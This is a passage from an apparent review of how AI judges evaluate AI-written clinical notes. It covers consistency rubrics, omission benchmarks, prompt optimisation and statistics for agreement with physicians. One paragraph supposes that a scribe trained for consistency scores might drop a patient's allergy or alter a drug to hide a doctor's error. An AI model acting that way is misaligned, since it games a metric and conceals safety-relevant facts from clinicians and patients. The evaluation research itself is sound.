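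The 51.3% therefore doesn't estimate what share of a scribe's errors a judge would catch. A transcript would let the judge check the smoking history, which should raise the figure, but a scribe's errors may be more plausible than those in MEDEC, which would lower it. Evaluators can test their own judge by planting believable errors in notes they have checked, giving the judge the transcript, and counting the errors it catches and the correct notes it wrongly flags.

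### Three checks for logical consistency

Fatehi and colleagues score consistency with three checks on the note itself. For each, the judge follows a written rubric and gives a score from 0 to 3.

| Check | What the judge looks for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Findings and assessment | The findings support the assessment | Crackles in the right lung, pneumonia of the left |
| Assessment and plan | The assessment supports the plan | Pneumonia, but a plan that treats only asthma |
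| Section boundaries | Each item sits in its proper section | The doxycycline prescription under assessment |

The team adds the scores and divides by nine, so a perfect note gets 1. After up to three rounds of writing and revision, GPT-4.1's notes averaged 0.843 and the small model's averaged 0.778. The corpus's reference notes averaged 0.873.

Poor consistency was a reason for rejection in 56% of the small model's 62 rejected notes, and poor accuracy in only 5%. The model's average consistency fell from 0.803 to 0.777 over up to five rounds of revision. Fatehi and colleagues conclude that the model has the right facts but puts them in the wrong place. They had earlier seen it copy parts of the plan into the assessment while trying to add missing facts.

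A good part of this score therefore measures whether information is in the right section, rather than whether the note is logically consistent. Placement matters because a colleague who looks for a prescription under plan may not find it under assessment. But readers can't tell from a single average whether a note lost points for a misplaced prescription or for a plan that doesn't fit the diagnosis. The pass mark is 0.60, so a note needs six points out of nine. A note with perfect scores on two checks and zero on the third gets six, so it would pass even if its plan had nothing to do with its diagnosis.

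The three checks also do not compare the subjective part with the plan. Suppose a draft lists the penicillin allergy under subjective and amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, under plan. The draft could still score nine out of nine, because the findings support the assessment, amoxicillin is a common treatment for the assessed pneumonia, and every item is in its proper section. An evaluator who uses this method should add a direct comparison of the patient's allergies and current medicines with the treatments in the plan.

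The reference notes scored highest, which Fatehi and colleagues see as a good sign that the measure is valid. This is weak evidence, because those notes are artificial too and no clinician scored any of the notes for consistency.

Fixed rules can cover some of what a general rubric misses. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes rules that check summaries of patient records for events in the wrong order, conditions that can't both be true, numbers or units that differ from the record, and statements whose necessary consequence is missing. A rule of this kind could flag a note that contains both "takes no regular medicines" and "continue regular inhaler". But it can only find contradictions that its developers anticipated.

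### How well models find contradictions

Brake and Schaaf (2024), of the health technology company Solventum, ran an early test in *Comparing Two Model Designs for Clinical Note Generation*. They asked five reviewers, three of them medical experts, to check 80 AI-written notes without seeing the transcripts. The reviewers judged whether each note gave the same age, gender and injured body part throughout, and whether it was coherent as a whole. Brake and Schaaf then put the same questions to Meta's Llama 2 and compared its answers with the reviewers' majority view.

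They measured agreement with kappa, but the percentages they report also make it possible to work out how many inconsistent notes the model found.

| Question | Inconsistent notes, by majority view | What Llama 2 flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | Both, and one sound note | 0.79 |
| Gender | 3 | All three | 1.00 |
| Body part | 5 | One | 0.32 |
| Coherence | 20 | None | 0.00 |

The perfect score on gender is therefore based on three notes. On coherence, the question closest to logical consistency, Llama 2 answered "consistent" every time. These results also depended heavily on the prompt, which here included two worked examples. With no examples, kappa was 0.38 for coherence but lower for the other three questions. With one example, of a consistent note, kappa was below 0.2 for all four questions.

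The reviewers also disagreed about what made a note incoherent. Two of the medical experts marked a note as incoherent if the history mentioned a problem that the plan didn't address, while the other three reviewers looked only for contradictions. The body-part question needed a clearer rule too, because reviewers disagreed about whether "left foot pain" and "left big toe pain" were consistent. To get useful consistency scores, an evaluator has to settle such cases in the instructions for both people and models. A problem that the plan doesn't address is better scored as an omission, so that omissions aren't also counted as inconsistencies.

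*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-4o on general documents, some of which contained one sentence that contradicted the rest. In one setting, GPT-4o flagged 79% of the contradictory documents but also 30% of the consistent ones. At that false-alarm rate, clinicians would waste a lot of time checking notes with no errors.

A narrower task produced much better results. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a specially trained model, RAD-LINTER, checked items from X-ray reports against evidence the researchers supplied. It flagged 97.7% of 262 inconsistent items and only 0.6% of 262 consistent ones. The researchers had balanced the test so that a system using only the items or only the evidence would score 50%, so the model must have compared the two.

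A narrower question is a plausible explanation for the difference in results, but the two studies don't prove it because they also used different models and texts. RAD-LINTER was given specific things to compare, while GPT-4o had to search a whole document for a conflict that might not exist. For clinical notes, this favours specific questions, such as whether the plan contains a drug the patient is allergic to, over a general question about coherence.

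### Consistent notes can be false

The invented consultation shows why accuracy and consistency need separate scores. In every case in the table below, the patient says she is allergic to penicillin, but the doctor's prescription and the scribe's draft vary.

| Doctor prescribes | Draft records | Accurate? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxycycline | Penicillin allergy, doxycycline | Yes | Yes |
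| Doxycycline | Penicillin allergy, amoxicillin | No | No |
| Doxycycline | No known allergies, amoxicillin | No | Yes |
| Amoxicillin | Penicillin allergy, amoxicillin | Yes | No |

The draft with "no known allergies" and amoxicillin is the most dangerous of the four because nothing in it looks wrong. If the draft listed the allergy alongside amoxicillin, a colleague would probably question it. Without the allergy, a reader can find the two errors only by comparing the draft with the transcript.

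Training a scribe to raise its consistency score could also do harm when the doctor really does prescribe amoxicillin. The scribe might learn to drop the allergy or change the drug, which would hide the doctor's mistake from the next reader. It should keep both entries and alert the doctor before they sign the note.

Clinicians' ratings of real drafts can differ in the same way. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists rated AI-written notes particularly high for internal consistency and somewhat lower for accuracy.

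Averaging the accuracy and consistency scores would give similar results for a false but consistent note and a note that faithfully records a doctor's mistake. The developer needs to fix the AI scribe that wrote the false note, and someone needs to call the doctor who made the mistake.

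## Scoring completeness

A judge can check whether a statement is accurate by looking for it in the transcript, but an omission leaves no statement to check. To notice that a draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, a reviewer has to recall that the patient mentioned it and then search the note for it.

Evaluators usually score completeness as the percentage of facts on a fact sheet that the note records. Like percentage accuracy, this is a poor measure of harm. A draft that omits the allergy and the rash it caused still records 18 of the 20 facts, and its score of 90% meets the completeness requirement that Fatehi and colleagues set for their verifier.

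### Omissions in published audits

Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. The highest figure comes from *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, which compared 42 notes of 14 simulated visits with checklists that clinical experts had drawn up. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, of which 86.3% were omissions, 10.5% additions and 3.2% incorrect facts. The model left out the recommendation to admit a pneumonia patient to hospital and the results of a heart failure patient's heart scan.

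The researchers ran each transcript through the model three times, and the errors changed from one run to the next. Only 53% of the listed facts were correct in all three notes. Nearly 30% were correct in just one or two, so the model could evidently record many of the facts it sometimes missed.

The 86.3% figure is a poor guide to current scribes because it comes from an early version of GPT-4 with a one-line prompt. The share of omissions also depends on the checklist, because a longer one gives reviewers more chances to mark something as missing without giving them more chances to find an invented fact. Even so, omissions were more than half of the errors in all three audits, so a judge that can't find them will miss most of the errors that human reviewers mark.

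### Making notes with a known omission

Fox and colleagues built a benchmark that tests whether judges can find omissions. Their study is a company preprint, but they published the test notes, prompts and nearly all of the judges' verdicts, so others can check most of the work.

The team began with clinicians' notes that it had repaired against fact sheets. A model then located every place in each note that stated a given fact. Of 1,791 facts, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place, so deleting a single mention would not remove them from the note. For example, deleting a penicillin allergy from the allergies section doesn't remove it if the plan also mentions it. The benchmark therefore contains three kinds of omission, shown here with invented examples.

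| What remains in the note | Example | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No mention of the allergy anywhere | 150 |
| A fragment | "Previous rash with an antibiotic", without the drug's name | 86 |
| A full restatement | No entry under allergies, but the plan reads "doxycycline, as allergic to penicillin" | 57 |

For most of these notes, software deleted the relevant words and a model repaired the grammar where necessary. Two models from different companies then checked the result. A complete removal passed only if the fact was gone from the whole note, every other fact remained, and the note read naturally. Of 126 complete removals, 71 (56.3%) passed, compared with 114 of 151 partial removals (75.5%). Complete removals most often failed because some trace of the fact survived or the note looked cut. The team discarded every note that failed. A physician who co-wrote the study reviewed six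 of these and agreed with the decision each time.

The evaluation set, which includes some notes from an earlier version, has 293 notes with one omission each and 202 with one commission error each. Each of these notes is paired with a version that lacks the error but is otherwise identical, making 495 pairs.

### Eight judges and paired discrimination

Fox and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge and varied three things. They asked the judge either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. The judge answered either yes or no, or with a score from 0 to 10. They asked either once or eight times, combining the eight answers into one. They ran each of the eight resulting designs three times, with the model's reasoning switched off and answers limited to 1,024 tokens, to match the budgets they say are usual for such evaluations.

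The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the faulty note scores lower than its sound version, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses averages 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. One judge design gave the faulty note a lower score in about 27% of omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in about 63%. Its paired discrimination was therefore 0.27 plus half of 0.63, or about 0.585.

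The last two columns in the table show how the same judges did on single notes, which they had to flag or pass.

| Asked about | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
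| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and gaps | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and gaps | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and gaps | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and gaps | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight designs did much worse on omissions (0.50 to 0.63) than on commissions. This is unsurprising for the four designs that asked only about support, because the judge had no reason to mark down a note for leaving something out, so 0.500 is close to the expected result. The other four also asked about gaps, which makes them a better test of whether a judge can detect omissions, but their best result was still only 0.634.

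On single notes, which are the more realistic test, the designs that caught about 40% of omissions also flagged about 32% of sound notes. Clinicians would soon stop trusting those flags. The designs with few false alarms caught almost no omissions.

The team repeated two of the designs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between commissions (0.951 and 0.961) and omissions (0.551 and 0.683) remained. But when Gemini gave a score for both support and gaps, it caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and flagged no more than 3.6% of the sound ones. No GPT-5.4 design in the table came close to that. Users cannot switch Gemini's reasoning off completely, so the improvement could come from the model or from the reasoning.

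The gap between commissions and omissions therefore appears in two families of models. The stronger claim, that a simple judge can't usefully flag an omission in a single note, rests on results from GPT-5.4 without reasoning. DeLucia and colleagues (2026), whom Fox and colleagues cite, independently found that judges performed near chance when scoring the completeness of chatbot answers. Fox and colleagues also acknowledge one contrary result from a group of papers on judge reliability, which includes a July 2026 systematic review and benchmark by Dahlberg and colleagues. Given Gemini's results, some judges may well do better than these eight.

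### Changes that moved the threshold

In the MEDEC test, adding a question about completeness made the judge flag more texts but didn't help it tell faulty texts from sound ones. Most of the changes Fox and colleagues tried on omissions likewise only moved the threshold for flagging. Asking about gaps raised detection in all four comparisons, but false alarms rose too. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both rates. Each of these two changes added about 0.05 to paired discrimination on omissions, and asking eight times added about 0.04. Voting across repeated answers can average out a judge's random errors, but it can't help much if the judge misses the same fact every time.

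Rewording an instruction to Composo's own production judge worked better. The instruction had said that omissions were not errors. Deleting it didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6% without raising the false-alarm rate. However, that rate was already 12.1%, and paired discrimination on omissions reached only 0.556.

The team also used GEPA, a program that improves a prompt by running it on example notes, having a second model read an account of the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeping rewrites that score better. In the main test, the team chose the best prompts on 20 consultations and tried them on 47 that the program had never used. The prompt for a simple judge gained 7.3 percentage points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations but only 0.4 points on the other 47. A prompt for checking individual facts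 gained 5.2 points on the 20 and lost 2.3 on the 47. An evaluator who had tested only on the 20 would have adopted both prompts. These differences are all well within the variation between runs, since three runs of the same unoptimised judge ranged from 0.531 to 0.649.

AbsenceBench, a 2025 study outside medicine, probably explains these failures. Fu and colleagues gave models an original text and an edited copy. The models were good at finding additions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate one piece of text to another, because a gap contains no text to relate to. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the loss, but a person evaluating a scribe can't do that without already knowing where the gaps are.

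Another possible reason for GEPA's failure is that every prompt in every search ran with reasoning switched off. An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but without reasoning the judge had almost no room to do this.

### Checking the note fact by fact

A better approach is to replace the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" The judge then has something definite to look for. The idea is older than this study, as Fox and colleagues note, since a 2023 method called MED-OMIT already listed facts to measure omissions in medical summaries. They built a version with several steps:

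1. Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the important facts with supporting evidence. In one part of the test, it listed 39.2 facts per note on average.
2. GPT-5.5 removes facts that are unsupported, duplicated or too trivial for a note, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. This left 37.6.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully recorded, partly recorded or absent.
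4. GPT-5.5 looks again for the absent facts. It can change a verdict only by quoting words that really occur in the note.
5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

This method flagged 72 of the 293 notes with an omission (24.6%) and three of the 112 sound notes (2.7%). It caught 39.7% of the omissions rated critical in the benchmark.

How the verdicts are combined greatly affects how many omissions are caught. The team first averaged them into a completeness score, but one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average, so sound notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%. On the 47 consultations held back from GEPA, a threshold on that score caught 7.6% of omissions at a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% at the same rate, using the same verdicts. The team devised this rule after seeing the results from those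 consultations, which could have made it look too good, but it did slightly better on the remaining ones, catching 27.8%.

The second method uses the prompt from the earlier GEPA search, with reasoning turned on and a limit of 12,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 goes through the transcript's facts and scores the note from 0 to 10 in a single call. It gave nearly all sound notes exactly 10, so the team flagged a note when at least two of three runs scored it below 10. This method caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and 58.9% of the critical omissions, and it falsely flagged 6.2% of sound notes.

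Fox and colleagues report that the multi-step method costs 45 cents a note and the single prompt costs 4.6 cents per run. The three runs behind the 36.9% would therefore cost up to about 14 cents. A single run caught slightly more omissions, at false-alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%. The multi-step method's flags are easier to act on because each one includes the missing fact and its grade. The team treats the single prompt's flag as just a score, although the published prompt also includes an instruction to list what is missing.

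The two methods differ in how well they can substitute for an accuracy judge. The multi-step method's completeness score had a paired discrimination of only 0.661 on commissions, because adding an invented finding, such as a heart murmur, does not remove any facts from the note. The single prompt reached 0.978. Evaluators who use the multi-step method therefore need a separate check for invented and altered content.

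The team compared several judges on the same 131 omissions to find out why checking facts helps. A simple judge without reasoning had a paired discrimination of 0.570. Giving it the list of facts, but still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.634. A shorter version of the multi-step method, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. The list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts account for the rest.

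This explanation fits the multi-step method better than the single prompt. With reasoning on, the simple judge reached 0.670 without special instructions and the GEPA prompt reached 0.669, so the GEPA prompt was no better at telling faulty notes from sound ones. Its advantage was giving sound notes a perfect score, which made a practical threshold possible. The team did not test whether the simple judge would do the same with reasoning on, so an evaluator should try that before adopting the longer prompt.

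### Facts that appear twice

Both methods fail when a full restatement of the deleted fact remains elsewhere in the note. The multi-step method flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate. The single prompt flagged 53.3% of notes when the fact was completely removed and 27.9% when only a fragment remained.

It is debatable whether these notes omit anything. If the plan says that the woman is allergic to penicillin, a judge that marks the allergy as recorded is right. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of 61 such notes, so a reader who went straight to the usual section would miss it. That is a real risk for an allergy, but less so for a symptom that is missing from the history and appears in the assessment. In 37 of the 61 notes, the fact survived in the assessment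 or plan, which most readers will look at.

These cases are better treated as misplaced information. Without the 57 notes, the multi-step method's detection rate rises to 31% (72 of 236) and the single prompt's to 44% (104 of 236). Both still miss more than half of the clear omissions. To catch misplaced facts, an evaluator could check each section separately, as the team suggests, asking whether the allergy appears under allergies as well as whether it appears anywhere in the note.

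### Grading how much an omission matters

The rule of flagging any missing critical fact depends on grading the facts consistently. Without written definitions, the two models that Fox and colleagues tested agreed only slightly more often than chance. In most disagreements, the same model rated the detail as more important. It graded as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other model graded as supporting.

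The team then wrote a rubric with examples and four steps:

1. If a competent doctor might act differently because of the error, it is critical.
2. If the error removes a safeguard or creates a hidden risk, it is also critical.
3. If it only weakens the note as a record, it is supporting.
4. Anything else is peripheral.

Under this rubric, leaving out the woman's penicillin allergy is critical even though the doctor prescribed doxycycline, because the next doctor might prescribe penicillin. The cough's six-day duration is probably only a supporting detail, unless it affects the treatment.

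Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.18 to 0.66 with the rubric, but the increase overstates the rubric's effect because the models and the details had also changed. In a design closer to the original comparison, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement. When the models disagreed, the team used the lower grade.

The rubric also made the models stricter. One model graded 64% of a set of details as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. The physician author's checks suggest that "critical" is sometimes too strong. The models had graded seven of 20 benchmark facts as critical. The physician, who graded the same 20 without seeing the models' grades, agreed on only three of those seven.

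The physician also graded ten facts that had triggered the multi-step method's rule, and called one critical without seeing the model's grade. After reading the model's reasons, the physician agreed that six were critical. Some of those reasons were good. In one consultation, a cough seemed minor until the physician considered it alongside signs of a possible blood clot in the leg. But a reviewer who has just read an argument for a grade is more likely to accept it, so the true number is probably between one and six. The physician considered all ten at least supporting, so the flagged facts were worth recording.

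Loosening the rule causes too many false alarms. When the team also flagged notes that left out supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 35.7% because good notes often leave out such facts. Tightening the rule to match the physician's grades would probably reduce both rates, but the team has not tested this.

In another check, the physician reviewed ten notes on which the multi-step method and the best of the eight simple judges disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which method, the physician agreed with the multi-step method on all ten. In two cases, the simple judge may have flagged a different error from the one the physician was asked about. The other eight are good evidence that the method finds real gaps, such as a missing allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, but they are a small sample, and the physician had designed the study and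 knew its claims. The only clinician from outside the team checked the severity rubric on 12 findings from the companion study and agreed with nine of the grades. No one independent has confirmed that a good note would have included the facts the team deleted.

### Trying the judges on real scribes' notes

Fox and colleagues also ran three judges, with the same thresholds as before, on 261 notes by the commercial scribes in their companion study. A panel of AI models had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes. The other 174 had no confirmed error.

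| Judge | Benchmark: detection | Benchmark: false alarms | Scribes' notes: detection | Scribes' notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Multi-step method | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The thresholds did not transfer from the benchmark to the scribes' notes. Each benchmark note has one planted error, but a real note often lacks several facts. The multi-step method marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent in the scribes' notes, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark's. The single prompt's threshold depended on sound notes getting a perfect score, but only 55.8% of the cleared notes did.

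Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions. The panel that cleared the notes confirmed only 6.1% of the omissions it reviewed, compared with 24.6% of the fabrications and 32.2% of the wrong doses. Many of the rejected omissions were harmless, but a strict panel will also have cleared some notes that a clinician would want corrected. The false-alarm rates in the table are therefore upper limits.

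The simple judge did much better here than on the benchmark. This doesn't necessarily mean that it can find omissions, because a note with a confirmed omission may also contain wrong statements, which the judge is good at catching. With a new threshold chosen on these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% at a 5.2% false-alarm rate, slightly more than the simple judge and with about half the false alarms. The team didn't set a new threshold for the multi-step method, so it hasn't shown that the method can reach an acceptable false-alarm rate on real notes. The method flagged 45 of the 87 notes, and in 34 of them it named the fact that the panel had confirmed as missing, though the team checked this by matching words, not by asking a clinician.

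To set the threshold for either method, an evaluator needs a clinician-checked sample of notes from the scribe under test. Without it, a change in the share of flagged notes could mean that the scribe is leaving out more facts or just that its notes are shorter.

### How human reviewers compare

People also miss omissions, but perhaps no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked primary care physicians to review the drafts. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. If the same is true of clinical notes, missing omissions more often than other errors is a weakness of AI judges rather than of reviewing in general.

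The detection rates can't be compared directly with those of the two fact-checking methods on the benchmark, although they look similar, because Biro's physicians reviewed short messages and had no source document to check them against. In the published studies Fox and colleagues collected, human reviewers caught about 25% to 92% of errors, depending on the task and whether they had the source. The team did not have clinicians review its own benchmark, which would have been the fairest comparison.

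The planted-error study is more useful as a warning about relying on the signing clinician to catch errors. According to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, the 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all of them. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe to use.

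## Measuring whether the judge agrees with the experts

Planted errors show whether a judge can find faults that an evaluator has put into a note, but not whether clinicians would accept its verdicts on ordinary notes, where nobody knows in advance what is wrong. To test that, evaluators have experts and the judge assess the same notes and calculate how much they agree. The result depends heavily on the statistic used, and a judge that never flags anything can score well on some common ones.

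### Agreement on flags

Raw agreement is the share of notes on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but when faulty notes are rare, it can be high even for a judge that misses them all. Suppose experts flag 10 of 100 notes for a serious error. Judge A flags none, and Judge B flags 10, including five that the experts flagged. Both judges have 90% raw agreement with the experts.

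| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 0 | 5 |
| Flagged only by the experts | 10 | 5 |
| Flagged only by the judge | 0 | 5 |
| Flagged by neither | 90 | 85 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is how often the judge and the experts would agree if each kept the same flagging rate but picked notes at random. Judge B and the experts each flag 10% of notes, so by chance they would both flag 1% (10% × 10%) and both pass 81% (90% × 90%), for 82% agreement. Kappa is the actual agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so judge B gets (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44. Judge A passes every note, so its chance agreement is 90%, the same as its actual agreement, and its kappa is 0.

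The same thing happens with real ratings. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI models' answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers by a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and on 82.9% of those by the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was lower for the small model (0.618 against 0.656), because only about 14% of its answers were correct and so more of the agreement was due to chance.

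Some researchers think kappa is too harsh when one verdict is rare and report alternatives, but these can be too lenient. Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is just twice the raw agreement minus one, so judges A and B both get 0.80. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives judge A, which found nothing, a slightly higher score than judge B (0.89 versus 0.88).

Kappa has a different weakness in that it changes with the share of faulty notes. Judge B catches half of the faulty notes and wrongly flags 5 of the 90 sound ones. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only 2% of the notes were faulty, its kappa would fall to about 0.21. Evaluators should therefore publish both rates alongside kappa, because readers can't work them out from kappa alone.

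### Agreement on scores

Ordinary kappa treats a judge's 4 against an expert's 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more. With the usual quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the gap, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and for both yes-or-no answers and scores. It also allows for missing ratings, which helps when each clinician has time to rate only some of the notes.

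The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the notes, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Different versions of the ICC can give very different results for the same data. A constant gap between raters counts as error in the absolute-agreement version but not in the consistency version. Both versions can be calculated for a single rater's score or for the average of several raters' scores, which is more reliable. In research papers, ICC(3,k) usually means the consistency of an average and ICC(A,1) the absolute agreement of a single score.

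Suppose experts score four notes 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and a judge scores the same notes 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% |
| ICC, consistency, single score | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, single score | 0.77 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Mean difference | 1 point too high |

The mean difference is the easiest of these to act on. The evaluator subtracts the experts' score from the judge's score for each note and averages the results. The limits of agreement, which lie 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, show how much the gap varies. About 95% of the differences should fall between them if the differences are roughly normally distributed. In this example the gap is always one point, so subtracting it from the judge's scores would make them match the experts' exactly. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, the limits would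 run from 1.9 points below the experts' score to 3.9 points above it, and no correction would make the judge's score for a single note trustworthy.

A judge's scores can correlate well with experts' scores and still be much too high. In *Automated chain-of-thought evaluation framework for large language model–generated emergency department documentation*, Choi, Seo and Kim (2025) compared AI judges with four experienced emergency physicians on 33 AI-written records of simulated patients. The best judge, Claude 3.7, had a rank correlation of 0.712 with the physicians. But all the judges scored the records higher than the physicians did, by an average of 5.37 to 9.00 points depending on the model and prompt, on a scale from 5 to 25. Even the smallest of these gaps was more than a quarter of the scale. Such a judge could help rank records, but if a hospital applied the physicians' pass mark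 to its scores, far too many records would pass.

Choi and colleagues also report ICCs above 0.919, but these compare each judge's scores with its own scores on repeated runs. They show that the judges were stable, though a stable judge could still be wrong by the same amount every time. The team had refined its prompts by comparing the judges' scores with the experts', apparently on the same records, so the correlations may also overstate the agreement.

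### Agreement between raters who ignore the notes

The high agreement figures in Suki's 2025 study come from the kind of index known as within-group agreement, or r_wg. For each note, r_wg is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the actual ratings to the variance of random ratings. On a five-point scale, random ratings have a variance of (5² − 1) ÷ 12 = 2.

Suppose one rater gives every note a 4 and another gives every note a 5. The variance of the two scores is 0.5, so r_wg is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, for every note, even though neither rater has distinguished good notes from bad ones. The absolute-agreement ICC would be zero, because none of the variation in scores comes from differences between the notes.

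| Measure | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often do the judge and experts give the same verdict? | High whenever one verdict is rare |
| Cohen's kappa | How much better than chance is their agreement? | Changes with the share of faulty notes |
| Weighted kappa | The same, if large gaps matter more than small ones | Depends on the weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Do several raters agree better than chance, even with ratings missing? | Low when the notes are much alike |
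| ICC, consistency | Do the raters see the same differences between notes? | Ignores a constant gap |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Do the raters give the same notes the same scores? | Low when the notes are much alike |
| Mean difference and limits of agreement | How far will the judge be from the experts on one note, and in which direction? | Doesn't show whether the judge can rank notes |
| r_wg | Do the raters give a note similar scores? | Can be high when raters ignore the notes |

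### A judge that scored record summaries much as physicians did

The best-known favourable result comes from the Wisconsin and Epic team behind the PDSQI-9. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges summaries that seven physicians had already rated, along with the same source notes and rating form. They used 160 of the 200 summaries for development and the other 40 for testing. Each judge scored every test summary seven times, and the team compared the median of those scores with the physicians' median.

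OpenAI's o3-mini, shown five scored examples, reached an ICC of 0.818. It took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes and cost an estimated $50. On a second set of 31 summaries, which listed patients' diagnoses and were rated on a different form, its ICC was 0.710.

These texts summarised several past encounters from a patient's record rather than a single visit, and there was no transcript to check them against. The study therefore doesn't show how well o3-mini would judge a scribe's notes.

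The ICC was also the consistency version, ICC(3,k), and the other statistics in the paper show what it leaves out.

| Judge | ICC(3,k) | Krippendorff's alpha | Median difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five examples | 0.818 | 0.677 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.730 | 0.574 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, no examples | 0.733 | 0.429 | 1 point too high |

GPT-4o and Mixtral have similar ICCs, but Mixtral typically scored a point too high, and its alpha is much lower. Their values for Gwet's AC2, the version of AC1 for scores, are also nearly the same (0.771 and 0.763). Even o3-mini usually scored one point above the physicians when it differed from them.

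The 0.818 is also the reliability of an average, that of the judge's median and the physicians' median, which nobody plans to use. By the standard conversion, the figure for a single score is 0.818 ÷ (2 − 0.818), or 0.69, which is close to the alpha. That is still a good result. But the paper calls the judge comparable to experts because it compares the judge's result with the physicians' own reliability of 0.867, and that comparison isn't valid because 0.867 is the reliability of the average of a panel of physicians.

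In a better comparison, Croxford and colleagues substituted the judge for each physician in turn and found no significant change in the panel's reliability. However, one bad rater has little effect on the reliability of a panel of seven. If each physician's individual reliability is about 0.57, as the earlier study of the form implies, seven of them together reach about 0.90. Replacing one physician's scores with random numbers would lower that only to about 0.83. A judge much worse than a physician could therefore pass this test, particularly with only 40 summaries.

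The ICC of 0.818 may also overstate how well the judge agrees with the physicians. Its confidence interval runs from 0.772 to 0.854, but with 40 summaries it should be about 0.66 to 0.90, so the team seems to have pooled the scores for the form's separate items and counted each one as a separate observation. Pooling can raise the ICC by itself. If the physicians and the judge both give nearly every summary 5 for being comprehensible and 3 for synthesis, their pooled scores will agree well even if they disagree completely about which summaries are better.

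### Rubrics written for each case

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested a method closer to scoring an AI scribe. Canvas Medical, which makes a medical-records system with a built-in AI scribe called Hyperscribe, funded and led the study. The study covered 823 encounters or parts of encounters, 736 of them real.

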